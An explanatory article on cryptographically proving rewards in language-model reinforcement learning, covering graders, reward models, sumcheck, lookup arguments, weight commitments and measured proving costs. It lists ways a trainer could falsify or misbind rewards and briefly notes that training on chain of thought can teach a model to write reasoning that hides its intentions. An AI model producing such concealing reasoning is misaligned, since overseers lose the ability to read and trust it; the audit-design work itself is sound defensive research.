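# Proving reward-model scores and program-checked rewards in reinforcement learning training

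## What would a proof of a reward have to show?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own answers. The model answers a question, a procedure outside the model gives the answer a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after the initial training on large bodies of text, to make models helpful in conversation and better at mathematics and programming.

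Usually only the trainer, the party that runs the training, sees the rewards. An auditor, the party that checks the trainer's claims, has to trust the trainer's account of how they were computed. In principle, the trainer could attach to each reward a cryptographic proof that a declared scoring rule produced it, without handing over the data or the model. Whether this is practical depends heavily on the scoring rule. If the rule is an ordinary program, the obvious tool is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a system that proves that a program ran correctly. It is an open question whether a zkVM could produce proofs fast enough for a real training run.

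### From prompt to weight update

In each round of training, the software takes a prompt, such as a maths question, and samples several responses from the policy, which is the model being trained. The responses differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and an update to the policy's weights makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a paid service that runs this loop, describes it as a cycle of sampling, grading and updating.

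The update often depends on how a response did against the other responses to the same prompt. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, describes how the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples multiple responses and uses them to estimate how much better than expected each one was. If the policy writes eight responses to one question, and two are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. A right response then counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25 (the published algorithm also divides by the spread of the group). If the trainer mistakenly records a 1 for one of the wrong responses, the average rises to 0.375, that response counts +0.625, and the values of the other seven all fall.

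Rewards can come from a reward model or a programmatic verifier, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of each. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's preferences that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. It can score answers that have no answer key. For example, a model asked to explain opportunity cost may reply that it is the value of the next best alternative, such as the wages a student gives up by studying for an hour. A programmatic verifier is software that checks a response. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the final number from the response, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against known cases, such as the tenth Fibonacci number being 55. Some rewards combine both kinds of source. An example in OpenAI's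 guide gives equal weight to an exact-match check and a score from another language model.

Machine-learning researchers call program-checked rewards "verifiable rewards", meaning that a program can check the response. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term, recalls that the method was originally going to be named after "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" covers more, because a unit test can accept many different correct programs where no single true answer exists. The term can be misleading here, because a reward can be verifiable in this sense even if no one outside the company can check that the trainer ran the program or recorded what it returned.

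### Commitments, proofs and circuits

A commitment is a short value, published in advance, that fixes data without revealing it. The trainer usually makes one with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, with no feasible way to find two inputs that share one. The trainer hashes a response together with a random number, publishes only the fingerprint, and can later open the commitment to that response and no other. Without the random number, an auditor could work out a committed reward of 0 or 1 by hashing both values and seeing which fingerprint matches. For large collections, trainers use a Merkle tree, in which they hash every item and then hash the hashes in pairs until a single root remains. Showing that one item belongs under the root takes one hash per level, or about thirty for a billion items.

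A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince the auditor that it holds hidden data meeting a stated condition. *ZKBoost* (2026), on proofs of training for decision-tree models, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), on the same problem for language models, both set out the properties such a proof needs:

- Completeness: an honest trainer can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: a false claim passes only with negligible probability. *ZKBoost* asks for the stronger "knowledge soundness", under which anyone who produces an accepted proof must actually possess the hidden data.
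- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the data.
- Succinctness, which *zkLLMPoT* adds: the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

Underneath, most proof systems work on circuits, which are lists of equations over a finite field. A finite field here is the integers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. Each equation is a constraint, and the number of constraints largely sets the cost of proving. The last step of the graded sum makes a good example. Let a be the number extracted from the response, t the reference answer (both smaller than p), and d = a − t. The trainer supplies the reward r and one further number z, and proves two constraints:

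r · d = 0  and  d · z = 1 − r

If the answer is right, d is 0 and the second equation forces r to be 1. If the answer is wrong, the first equation forces r to be 0, and the trainer satisfies the second by choosing z as the inverse of d. No choice of z makes a wrong reward pass. The number z is a hint, a value that the trainer computes outside the proof and the circuit only checks. Finding an inverse takes more computation than checking it, which takes one multiplication, so proof systems save a lot of computation by using hints.

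Neural networks fit circuits less well. Graphics processors compute in floating-point numbers and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Finite-field arithmetic never rounds, so most systems convert the network to fixed-point arithmetic (scaled integers) and prove a slightly different computation from the one the hardware performed.

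### The claim

With these tools the claim itself is short. For a committed prompt and a committed response, the trainer asserts that

r = R(prompt, response)

where R is a scoring rule that the trainer committed to before training began. The auditor sees the commitments and the reward. The trainer keeps the prompt, the response and possibly R to itself, and proves that they match the commitments and that R yields r.

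The condition about timing matters because a trainer who can pick R after seeing the responses can write a program that contains a table of every response and the reward the trainer wants to give it. The proof would be valid but useless. The commitment to R must also cover everything that affects the result. For a math grader, this includes the reference answer and the rule for extracting the model's answer; for a unit-test runner, the tests and the time limit; for a reward model, the weights and the numerical settings. For example, changing a math grader's reference answer from 77 to 76 flips the reward without changing the grader's code.

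Experimental evidence supports being strict about what the proof covers. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built proofs for reward models that one company runs for another. The provider might swap in a cheaper or outdated model, alter the numerical configuration, replay an old score, or attach a valid proof to the wrong request. They compared their system with a generic proof that a neural network had been evaluated correctly, wrapped for checking on a blockchain. The generic proof remained valid after six classes of substitution in the surrounding fields, because the proved statement did not include those fields. Their own checks rejected all six. Liao and colleagues designed the weak baseline themselves and ran it on two small models, so the result is better read as a demonstration of the gap than as a survey of existing systems.

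R must also be a computation. Some rewards depend on an outside source, such as a human rater, a physical experiment or a web page. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge proofs can cover all computations that consult such a source, even if the prover and verifier may work far longer than the computation takes. The source can avoid this limit by cryptographically signing each of its answers. A trainer could then prove that a reward follows from a rating that a particular rater signed, but not that the rater read the response carefully.

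Existing proof systems cover part of this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts them into proofs of inference (that a committed model produced a given output), proofs of training and fine-tuning (that each update followed the declared procedure), and audits of a single property of training. A reward model computes its score by inference, so the first group covers it. A rule-based reward fits none of the groups well because it involves no neural network.

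### What a false reward could buy

The clearest case is a customer who outsources training. In OpenAI's service, the customer defines the grader and uploads the prompts, and OpenAI samples responses, grades them and updates the model. Graders can use string checks, text-similarity measures, scores from a model, or Python code. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents a similar arrangement. (OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so these examples illustrate the arrangement rather than a growing market.) A dishonest provider could save money by scoring with a smaller model than the customer specified, or by running only three of thirty unit tests. The customer would receive a trained model, perhaps a somewhat worse one, and have no good way to tell whether false rewards or a hard task limited its performance. Liao and colleagues describe a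 marketplace where the incentive to cheat is more direct, because workers are paid according to the scores of the responses they submit.

A regulator worries instead that the declared reward differs from the one used in training. A trainer might promise to reward refusals of dangerous requests and report such rewards, but train on different ones. The two can also differ by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and rewarding it can teach the model to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that reveals its intentions. The error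 went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. If Anthropic had committed to a reward rule that took only the final answer as input, it could not have proved the reward in any episode where the reasoning had changed the score.

But Redwood Research estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the fault. For honest mistakes, such an inspection takes far less work than a cryptographic proof. A proof is worth the extra work only where the auditor cannot rely on the trainer to do the inspection or report it truthfully.

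Current regulation requires less. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI models, providers must keep technical documentation, including details of the development process, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes proofs of training as stronger assurance for settings like the EU AI Act, but notes that these proofs hide the data and the model while generally revealing the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Keeping R secret involves a similar tradeoff. An auditor who may read R can judge whether it is the rule the trainer promised, but if R stays secret, the auditor learns only that the trainer used one unchanging rule.

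Even when R is public, a proof of the reward does not show that the response came from the policy. The trainer could also have sampled a hundred responses and recorded only the ten it liked, or proved the correct reward and then used a different number in the weight update. Ruling out these possibilities requires a proof that covers the whole training run, not just the reward.

### A design for the whole run

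The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). It describes an architecture for pre-training, the initial stage on large bodies of text, and for dense models, which use all their weights on every word. The architecture does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

Before training, the trainer writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step: the layers of the model, the optimiser, the numerical precision, the order in which processors add numbers together, the random seeds. It then publishes a single value

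h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights) )

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, and each root is the top of a Merkle tree. The specification itself stays private. This answers the trade-secret objection, but at the price just described for a secret R. To let a regulator enforce something definite, the authors add public claims that the trainer must commit to at the start, such as a ceiling on total computation or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase.

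At every training step, the trainer computes Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer and links them into a chain of hashes. A trainer could invent a consistent set of these commitments for a run that never took place, so a device under the auditor's control independently hashes the traffic between the machines. In a weaker version, a network card with attested software does this instead.

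The auditor commits to a random seed before training starts and reveals it only after signing off on the finished chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must prove, so a trainer who knew it early could cheat on all the others. For each selected step, the trainer loads the stored weights, runs the step again on its own processors and supplies the results as hints. A program inside a zkVM checks that the hints match the committed roots, then recomputes the sampled entries in the floating-point arithmetic that the hardware used. The circuit imitates this arithmetic by splitting each number into sign, exponent and mantissa.

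The paper's sampling figures are easy to reproduce. If a trainer has falsified 1% of the entries in a result, the probability that 4,605 random entries miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The guarantee across the whole run is much weaker. With 1,000 challenged steps and 1% of steps corrupted, the probability of missing every corrupted step is about 4 in 100,000, and the paper calls its protocol "detection-grade". If only one step in 10,000 is corrupted, 1,000 challenges miss every corrupted step about 90% of the time, so the protocol would be unlikely to catch a trainer who needs to falsify only a handful of rewards.

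Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the hardware has to compute in an exactly repeatable way. The proofs would add to that cost. By their figures, one full step needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, and a cluster of 1,024 processors proves about 10⁹ per second, so proving one step would take about seven hours and proving a thousand would take most of a year. They estimate that verification would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, but that assumes a layered mix of challenges, which cannot include proving a thousand complete steps.

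None of these figures comes from a working system. The authors expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that turns errors into weight changes, for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet shown. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a request for follow-up funding, still describes experiments and prototypes as future work.

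### Adding the reward

Reinforcement learning is listed as open problem 11 (OP-11). The base design assumes that the training data exist before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own training data during training. The paper sketches five additions to the design.

The specification would include the random seed and sampling settings for each response, so that the committed policy and the seed determine the response. The proof would then check that the policy produces the stored response from that seed, which closes the first gap above. Many algorithms also keep the policy close to a frozen earlier model, so the specification would refer to that model's commitment. Some algorithms ignore part of an update when the policy has moved too far, and the proof would have to check that condition for each sampled word.

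The remaining addition concerns R, and it differs between the two kinds of reward in Lambert's examples. A rule-based reward, such as whether code passes its test cases, goes straight into the specification. A reward model is itself the product of training, so the proposal is to give its training run a separate commitment, of the same form as h, and have the policy's specification refer to it. The auditor must then check two training runs. The reward model's data typically include human preferences, so the limit that Chiesa and colleagues proved applies here too. Without signatures from the raters, the trainer could have written the labels itself.

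Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore advise starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, in the style of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This removes the second training run and reduces checking the reward to checking a deterministic function. The advice is sound, but OP-11 gives the reward only a few lines, and the rest of the design does not yet support it. The published specification format lists matrix multiplications, attention, activation functions, normalisation and a few other neural-network operations, and the checking program rejects any operation outside that list. The list does not include extracting "77" from a page of text or running a Python function against its tests.

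## How is a reward model's score proved?

A reward model consists almost entirely of operations on that list, so it suits this design much better than a math grader does. Liao and colleagues have built a working prover for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Their measurements are the most direct evidence of the resources needed to prove a learned reward, and they also reveal some problems that faster hardware would not solve.

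### From text to score

A reward model is usually a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its final layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word.

Software splits the prompt and the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, in an embedding table. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X, one row per token. Each row is that token's hidden state, and every layer of the network rewrites it in two steps.

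The attention step moves information between tokens. After rescaling the rows of X to a standard size (normalisation), the layer multiplies them by three weight matrices to get Q, K and V, and then computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)  and  X ← X + A V W

where d is the width of Q and K, and W is another weight matrix. The matrix A records how much each token draws on each of the others. Softmax makes the entries in each row positive with a sum of 1, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For example, it turns 2, 1 and 0 into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

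The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It normalises X again and multiplies it by two weight matrices. It then applies a curved activation function to one of the results, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses a third weight matrix to restore the width of X. The layer adds this output to the hidden states and passes the sum to the next layer.

After the final layer, the model keeps only the last token's hidden state h, which can depend on the whole text. The reward is r = h · w, where w is an additional list of weights called the scalar head.

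Liao and colleagues split this computation into an ordered list of at most 32,768 small tasks, such as one matrix product or one addition. Each task gets its own proof, and equality checks ensure that each task's output is the next task's input. Without those checks, a trainer could give correct proofs for tasks that do not belong to the same computation.

### Matrix products

Most of a reward model's arithmetic is in its matrix products. An auditor could repeat them, but would need the weights and as much computation as the model itself uses. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check the products without the weights or that much computation. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced it, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, note that it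 suits computations arranged in layers, which is why many provers for neural networks use it.

A 2-by-2 example shows how it works. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The trainer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The auditor picks two random numbers, say u = 3 and v = 5. It uses u to blend the two rows of a matrix, with weights 1 − u = −2 and u = 3, and v to blend the two columns, with weights −4 and 5. (Setting u to 0 or 1 would just select one of the rows. The formula that extends a matrix from whole row and column numbers to arbitrary ones is its multilinear extension.) Blending C both ways gives

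8 · 19 − 10 · 22 − 12 · 43 + 15 · 50 = 166

Blending the rows of A gives (7, 8), and blending the columns of B gives (10, 12). If C is the product, 7 · 10 + 8 · 12 must also equal 166, and it does.

The auditor cannot compute that last sum, because it has neither A nor B. So the trainer writes the two lists as functions of a position k: the entries 7 and 8 become 7 + k, and the entries 10 and 12 become 10 + 2k. It sends the auditor their product,

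g(k) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 2k² + 24k + 70

The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, picks another random number, say k = 4, and computes g(4) = 198. The auditor now only has to check that the extension of A at (3, 4) is 11 and that the extension of B at (4, 5) is 18. Their product is 198, as required.

Suppose the trainer had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the corner of C. The target would be 181, and the correct g would no longer add up to it. The trainer could send a different polynomial that does, such as 2k² + 39k + 70. At k = 4 this polynomial equals 258, but 11 · 18 is still 198, so the auditor rejects. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of k, so the trainer avoids detection only if the auditor picks one of those values.

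The real protocol does the same arithmetic in a finite field, which has about 2²⁵⁴ elements in the prototype. Liao and colleagues bound the total error from all these random checks below 2⁻²²⁰. They note that the security of the whole system also depends on assumptions about elliptic curves and hash functions, so this bound is not the system's security level.

Larger matrices need more rounds, and each round halves the number of terms in the sum. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. With the protocol in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), the trainer can prove an n-by-n product by adding work proportional only to n² to the work of computing it. For n = 4,096, n² is about 17 million, while the ordinary method of computing the product uses about 69 billion multiplications. A circuit that spelled out the ordinary method would need a constraint for each of those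 multiplications.

The prototype also saves time by combining claims about matrix products of the same shape. It multiplies each claim by a random coefficient, adds the results, and proves the sum. Liao and colleagues estimate that the computation proof would take 1.35 times as long without this step, though they calculated that figure and did not run the slower version.

The auditor does not need to be present, because the trainer derives each random number by hashing everything that came before it in the proof, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash must cover the commitments, the declared model and the request. If it leaves one out, the trainer can see the random number first and then choose the missing item to suit it.

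### Softmax, activations and rounding

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but exponentials, activation functions and rounding need a lookup argument. The trainer and auditor agree on a public table that lists each permitted input next to its output, and the trainer proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

The prototype's lookup argument compares two sums of fractions. Take a table containing 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the trainer's hidden values are 1, 3 and 3. The trainer commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, and only then receives a random number β. It proves that

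1/(β+1) + 1/(β+3) + 1/(β+3) = 1/(β+1) + 2/(β+3)

where the left side has one fraction per hidden value and the right side has one per table entry, multiplied by its count. If one of the hidden values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(β+5). No set of counts could produce that term on the right, so the two sides would almost certainly differ at a random β. Another sumcheck proves that the sums are equal.

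Rounding shows why these tables matter. In fixed-point arithmetic with a scale of 256, the number 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.3 becomes 77. Their product is 29,568, which the model must divide by 256 to return to the original scale. The trainer supplies a quotient of 115 and a remainder of 128 as hints, and proves that

29,568 = 256 · 115 + 128

A lookup also proves that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. Without it, a quotient of 100 and a remainder of 3,968 would satisfy the equation too, and the trainer could influence the score by choosing how to round.

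The prototype builds softmax from these parts. It looks up the exponential of each entry, adds up the row, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and checks the multiplications. Normalisation needs a square root, which *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) replaces with a pair of inequalities. For a row (3, 4, 5, 6), the squares sum to 86, and dividing by the row's length, 4, gives 21 with remainder 2. Wang's method adds 1 for numerical stability, which gives 22. The trainer then supplies the root 4 as a hint and proves that 4² ≤ 22 < 5². Real systems scale the numbers up first to reduce rounding error.

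It is easy to make subtle mistakes in these constraints. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for models that generate text. The prover works in a small field, where numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion, so an equation can hold in the field even though it is false for ordinary integers. During development, a randomised search found wrong results that the checks would have accepted, and Solberg added a bound to exclude them. The lookup argument can fail in a similar way. If the trainer uses the same forbidden value exactly p times, where p is the size of the field, its fractions add up to zero and the check misses it. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into smaller groups. Liao and colleagues' prototype uses a much larger field, which rules out this attack.

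Solberg also proves that, for valid weights and inputs in range, each set of constraints accepts exactly one output. This property is as important as speed for rewards, because if the constraints accepted several nearby scores, the trainer could pick whichever it preferred.

### Tying the proof to the weights

At the end of the example, the auditor still had to check two numbers, 11 for A and 18 for B. If A holds hidden states, the equality checks tie it to the task that produced it. If B holds weights, something must tie it to the declared reward model. Otherwise the trainer could run a model that needs less compute, prove every multiplication correctly, and report that model's score.

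A polynomial commitment closes this gap. The trainer treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f, publishes a short commitment to f before training, and can later prove the value of f at any point. Such a proof is called an opening. The prototype uses a scheme known as KZG, which relies on a fact from school algebra: f(z) = y exactly when X − z divides f(X) − y without remainder. Take f(X) = X² + 2X + 3, so that f(2) = 11. Then

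X² + 2X + 3 − 11 = (X − 2)(X + 4)

and the trainer sends a commitment to the quotient X + 4. If it claimed that f(2) = 12, the division would leave a remainder and there would be no quotient to commit to.

The auditor checks the division at one point that nobody should know, which appears only in disguised form in the scheme's public parameters. Anyone who knows the point can forge openings. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), whose prototype also uses KZG-style commitments, generated its parameters locally and warns that they are good enough for measuring overhead but not secure against whoever generated them. A trainer therefore must not generate its own parameters. They should come from a public ceremony in which many parties each contribute randomness.

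Sumcheck ends with a claim about a matrix's multilinear extension, but KZG opens polynomials in one variable. The prototype therefore uses a method called Gemini, which repeatedly folds the list of weights in half to turn the claim into a handful of KZG openings. For each weight matrix, the auditor then checks that the opened value matches the published commitment and is the same value that the sumcheck used. Each matrix also has an identifier derived from the model, the layer and the matrix's role, so the trainer cannot use the weights of layer 3 in layer 7.

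Tying proofs to weights has long taken a lot of computation. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) found that committing to the weights of a small image classifier with hashes took about as much computation as proving the classification. *Artemis* (2024) described checks on committed data as a dominant bottleneck and cut their overhead for one image model from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

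### What one score costs

Liao and colleagues tested Skywork reward models on a machine with a 192-core processor and one A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Complete proofs took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds. The times below are in seconds, and the totals include up to three seconds for the trainer's own check of the proof and writing it out.

| Model and text length | Computing the score | Recording the steps | Proving the computation | Tying it to the weights | Total |
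|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 256 tokens | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| 1B, 1,024 tokens | 6.9 | 2.3 | 28.2 | 55.4 | 94.3 |
| 3B, 512 tokens | 5.6 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 94.3 | 122.9 |
| 8B, 512 tokens | 11.1 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 154.6 | 206.1 |

For the 8B model, tying the proof to the weights takes three quarters of the total time, and proving that the arithmetic was right takes a tenth. Checking is quick by comparison, taking the auditor 1.94 to 5.11 seconds per proof across all the models.

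These figures come from one to five runs per setting. The optimised system has no complete measurement for the hardest case, the 8B model at 1,024 tokens, but its weight step alone averages 198.3 seconds. An earlier version took 3,802 seconds for that step and over an hour and a half for the whole proof. The speedup cannot be attributed to any one change, because the two versions differ in what they prove and how they ran.

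Each proof takes 206 seconds, so the machine proves about 17 rewards an hour and would need 27 minutes for a single group of eight responses. Liao and colleagues therefore intend their system for audits and payments that can wait, and suggest returning the score immediately and the proof later. Training could work the same way if the auditor accepts finding out about a false reward after the policy has trained on it.

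### One proof for many responses

A training run scores huge numbers of responses with the same reward model, so it seems wasteful to open the same weights every time. Liao and colleagues did not build or measure a proof that covers several responses, so what follows is an estimate from their figures and the mathematics above.

In the 2-by-2 example, A could hold the hidden states of one response or of eight responses stacked together. More rows require more random numbers to blend them, but the sumcheck still ends with one claim about A and one about B, so the number of claims about the weights doesn't grow with the number of responses. Attention within each response, the lookups and the hidden states would still need separate work.

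For the 8B model at 512 tokens, the weight step takes 154.6 of the roughly 206 seconds needed for one response. If that step took the same time for a whole batch, and each response added the remaining 51.5 seconds, eight responses would take about 567 seconds, or 71 seconds each. In very large batches, the time per response would approach 51.5 seconds, so batching could reduce it by at most a factor of four.

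That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the weight step also takes longer as the amount of text grows. For the 8B model, it took 43.7 seconds longer when the length doubled from 512 to 1,024 tokens. If every additional response added that much, eight responses would take about 109 seconds each, and no batch size could reduce the time per response by much more than a factor of two.

Solberg's system gives a direct measurement of batching, though for a different prover and task. Proving one text of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model took 92.5 seconds, while proving four such texts in a single proof took 253 seconds, about a third less time per text. Solberg attributes the saving partly to sharing the weights and tables and partly to better use of the graphics processor. Shorter texts should gain more, since the shared work takes up a larger part of their proving time.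 Memory limits the batch size, and a proof of eight such texts did not fit on a processor with 96 GB.

Reusing openings across separate proofs would be simpler but risky. The evaluation points in the prototype depend on each request, so the trainer has to generate new openings every time. Liao and colleagues published estimates that treat this work as reusable, but they label them conditional for this reason. In Wang's method, a proof about a weight matrix can be reused for several multiplications. The values in that proof depend on a random number z, and a trainer that already knows z when it commits to a result can search for a false product that passes the check at z. Proving a batch together avoids this problem because the trainer commits to all the responses before it derives any random number. Reinforcement learning already collects responses in groups, so waiting for a full batch would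 add little delay.

### When the proved score differs

The prover uses fixed-point numbers, so its scores differ from the ordinary model's. Liao and colleagues compared the two versions on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with 200 pairs for each of 12 combinations of model size and text length. Both versions gave the same response the higher score in 93.5 to 99% of pairs.

The scores drift more as the text gets longer. At 128 tokens, the average error was between 0.09 and 0.15 points. At 1,024 tokens, it was 0.91 for the 1B model, 1.73 for the 3B model and 2.33 for the 8B model, and 5% of the 8B model's errors exceeded 7.3 points. The tests stopped at 1,024 tokens, but many responses from models trained to reason are far longer.

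An error in the scores affects training only if it changes how responses in the same group compare. The update depends on how far each response's score is above or below its group's average, so an error that raises every score in a group by five points has no effect.

One pair from the 8B test had more serious errors. The ordinary model scored the two responses 29.00 and 30.50, while the fixed-point model scored them 37.82 and 35.62. If these were the only two responses in a group, their advantages would be −0.75 and +0.75 under the ordinary model, and +1.10 and −1.10 under the fixed-point model. An update using the fixed-point scores would therefore make the first response more likely instead of less.

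Most flips are less dramatic, and ten of the 12 in the 8B test at 1,024 tokens involved pairs the model had scored almost equally. Small margins may be more common in training than in this test, though, because a group's responses all come from the same policy and can be very similar. Algorithms that divide by the spread of the group's scores also magnify small differences. If eight responses score within a tenth of a point of each other, a rounding error of the same size can reorder them, and the division turns the new order into full-sized updates.

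A flip may correct an error, since the ordinary model is often wrong too. Each test pair has a label for the better response, so the number of flips that were corrections can be worked out from the published accuracies. For the 8B model at 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 87% to 83%, so ten flips replaced a right preference with a wrong one and two did the reverse. For the 3B model at the same length, seven of ten flips were corrections. With so few flips, the only safe conclusion is that the fixed-point model is a slightly different reward model, possibly a worse one at 8B.

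The trainer should therefore declare the fixed-point model as the reward and train on its scores. If it trained on the ordinary scores and proved the fixed-point ones, the proof would cover scores that the update never used. If the auditor allowed for rounding by accepting any score within a set distance of the proved one, a trainer could reverse the order of close scores. A margin wide enough for the 8B model's average error of 2.3 points would let it reverse the pair above, whose ordinary scores were only 1.5 points apart. Solberg likewise requires a text-generation server to run the integer model that it proves.

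Declaring the fixed-point model as the reward model also means testing it as one before training starts. Liao and colleagues propose thresholds for average error, extreme errors and agreement, and the 8B model at 1,024 tokens needs finer numerical settings to meet them. Better settings need not slow the proof, as Solberg showed by dividing a scaling factor differently between queries and keys, which removed 53% of one model's loss in predictive quality.

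### What a reward proof must bind

A correct score can still be attached to the wrong response. The generic proof in Liao and colleagues' comparison detected only changes to the proof itself and to the reward. It missed six substitutions: a swapped request, model commitment, numerical configuration, checking program or task order, and a replayed result.

Liao and colleagues also ran 13 attacks against complete proofs from their own system, in each of three settings covering all the model sizes. The checks rejected every attack and accepted the unaltered proofs. Most of these attacks change a field that the checks compare directly, so the result shows that the comparisons are in place but gives little evidence about whether an expert could forge the mathematics inside a proof.

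A reward proof needs to bind at least the following:

- The request. The prototype hashes together the requester, fingerprints of the prompt and response, a number used only once, and a policy identifier. In training, the request would also need to name the run, the step and the response's place in its group, or a trainer could use one good score several times.
- The reward itself, exactly as the weight update will use it.
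- The commitment to the reward model's weights.
- The numerical configuration, which includes the scaling factors, the rounding rules, the lookup tables and the conversion of the final number into a reward. Solberg points out that the party running the model must never be the source of these constants, since whoever supplies the tables decides which functions the model computes.
- The version of the checking program.
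- The order of the proof tasks, which determines how the operations fit together into a model.
- A fingerprint of the complete proof package, so that nobody can alter it between the trainer and the auditor.

The trainer can register the weights, configuration and checking program once, before training. The request and the reward change with every response.

### What the prototype leaves open

The proof starts from hidden states, after the software has split the text into tokens and looked up their vectors. Liao and colleagues say that the proof does not cover these earlier steps. For training, this is the most serious gap in the system, because a trainer could attach the fingerprint of a bad response to the hidden states of a good one and still pass every check. The auditor would know only that some input received the reward, not whether that input was the committed response.

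The proof also doesn't cover the position of the last token. In a model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, the hidden state at an earlier position is the same as if the text had ended there. A trainer free to choose the position could pick the one where the response scored highest, which would keep later mistakes from lowering the reward.

Other systems have most of what is needed to fix this. Solberg commits to the embedding table along with the other weights and proves statements about token numbers, and Wang lists embedding among the components that his framework proves. The remaining step is splitting the text into tokens. An auditor who is allowed to read the response can do this itself. If the response has to stay secret, the trainer could commit to token numbers instead of text, which is straightforward when the policy and the reward model use the same vocabulary. If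 their vocabularies differ, the trainer has to prove the conversion, which is ordinary text-processing code rather than a neural network.

The other two gaps matter less to an auditor who works directly with the trainer. The prototype can post a short attestation to a blockchain, but the attestation covers only some of the checks, so a contract that relied on it alone could not verify the whole computation. An auditor who runs the complete check does not need the attestation.

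The complete check, however, reveals a little about the weights. Each proof gives the auditor the values of some weight polynomials at random points, and each value is one equation in the unknown weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 17 million unknowns, so a few proofs reveal almost nothing, but an auditor who collected proofs throughout a large training run could accumulate many equations. The risk is greater in Solberg's system, which opens far more of the committed data in each proof. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

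Random blinding can hide these values. *zkLLMPoT* adds it to both its commitments and its openings. The blinding in the commitments protects coarsely rounded weights from guessing, as the random number does for a committed reward of 0 or 1. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the outputs of commercial language models, masks every weight-dependent value with fresh randomness in each proof, so its privacy guarantee does not weaken as the number of proofs grows. Liao and colleagues leave this kind of hiding to future versions, and their timings do not include the time it would add.

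## How does the cost grow with larger reward models and written verdicts?

Proving one score from the 8B reward model takes 206.1 seconds on the machine that Liao and colleagues used, so proving a million would take about 57,000 hours, or six and a half years. Solberg timed ordinary serving software running a 32-billion-weight model, which read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.72 seconds. An 8B model reading 512 tokens does about a thirtieth of that work, which suggests 0.02 seconds per score without a proof, or six hours per million. The two measurements come from different graphics processors, so the comparison is rough, but proving a score clearly takes thousands of times as long as computing it.

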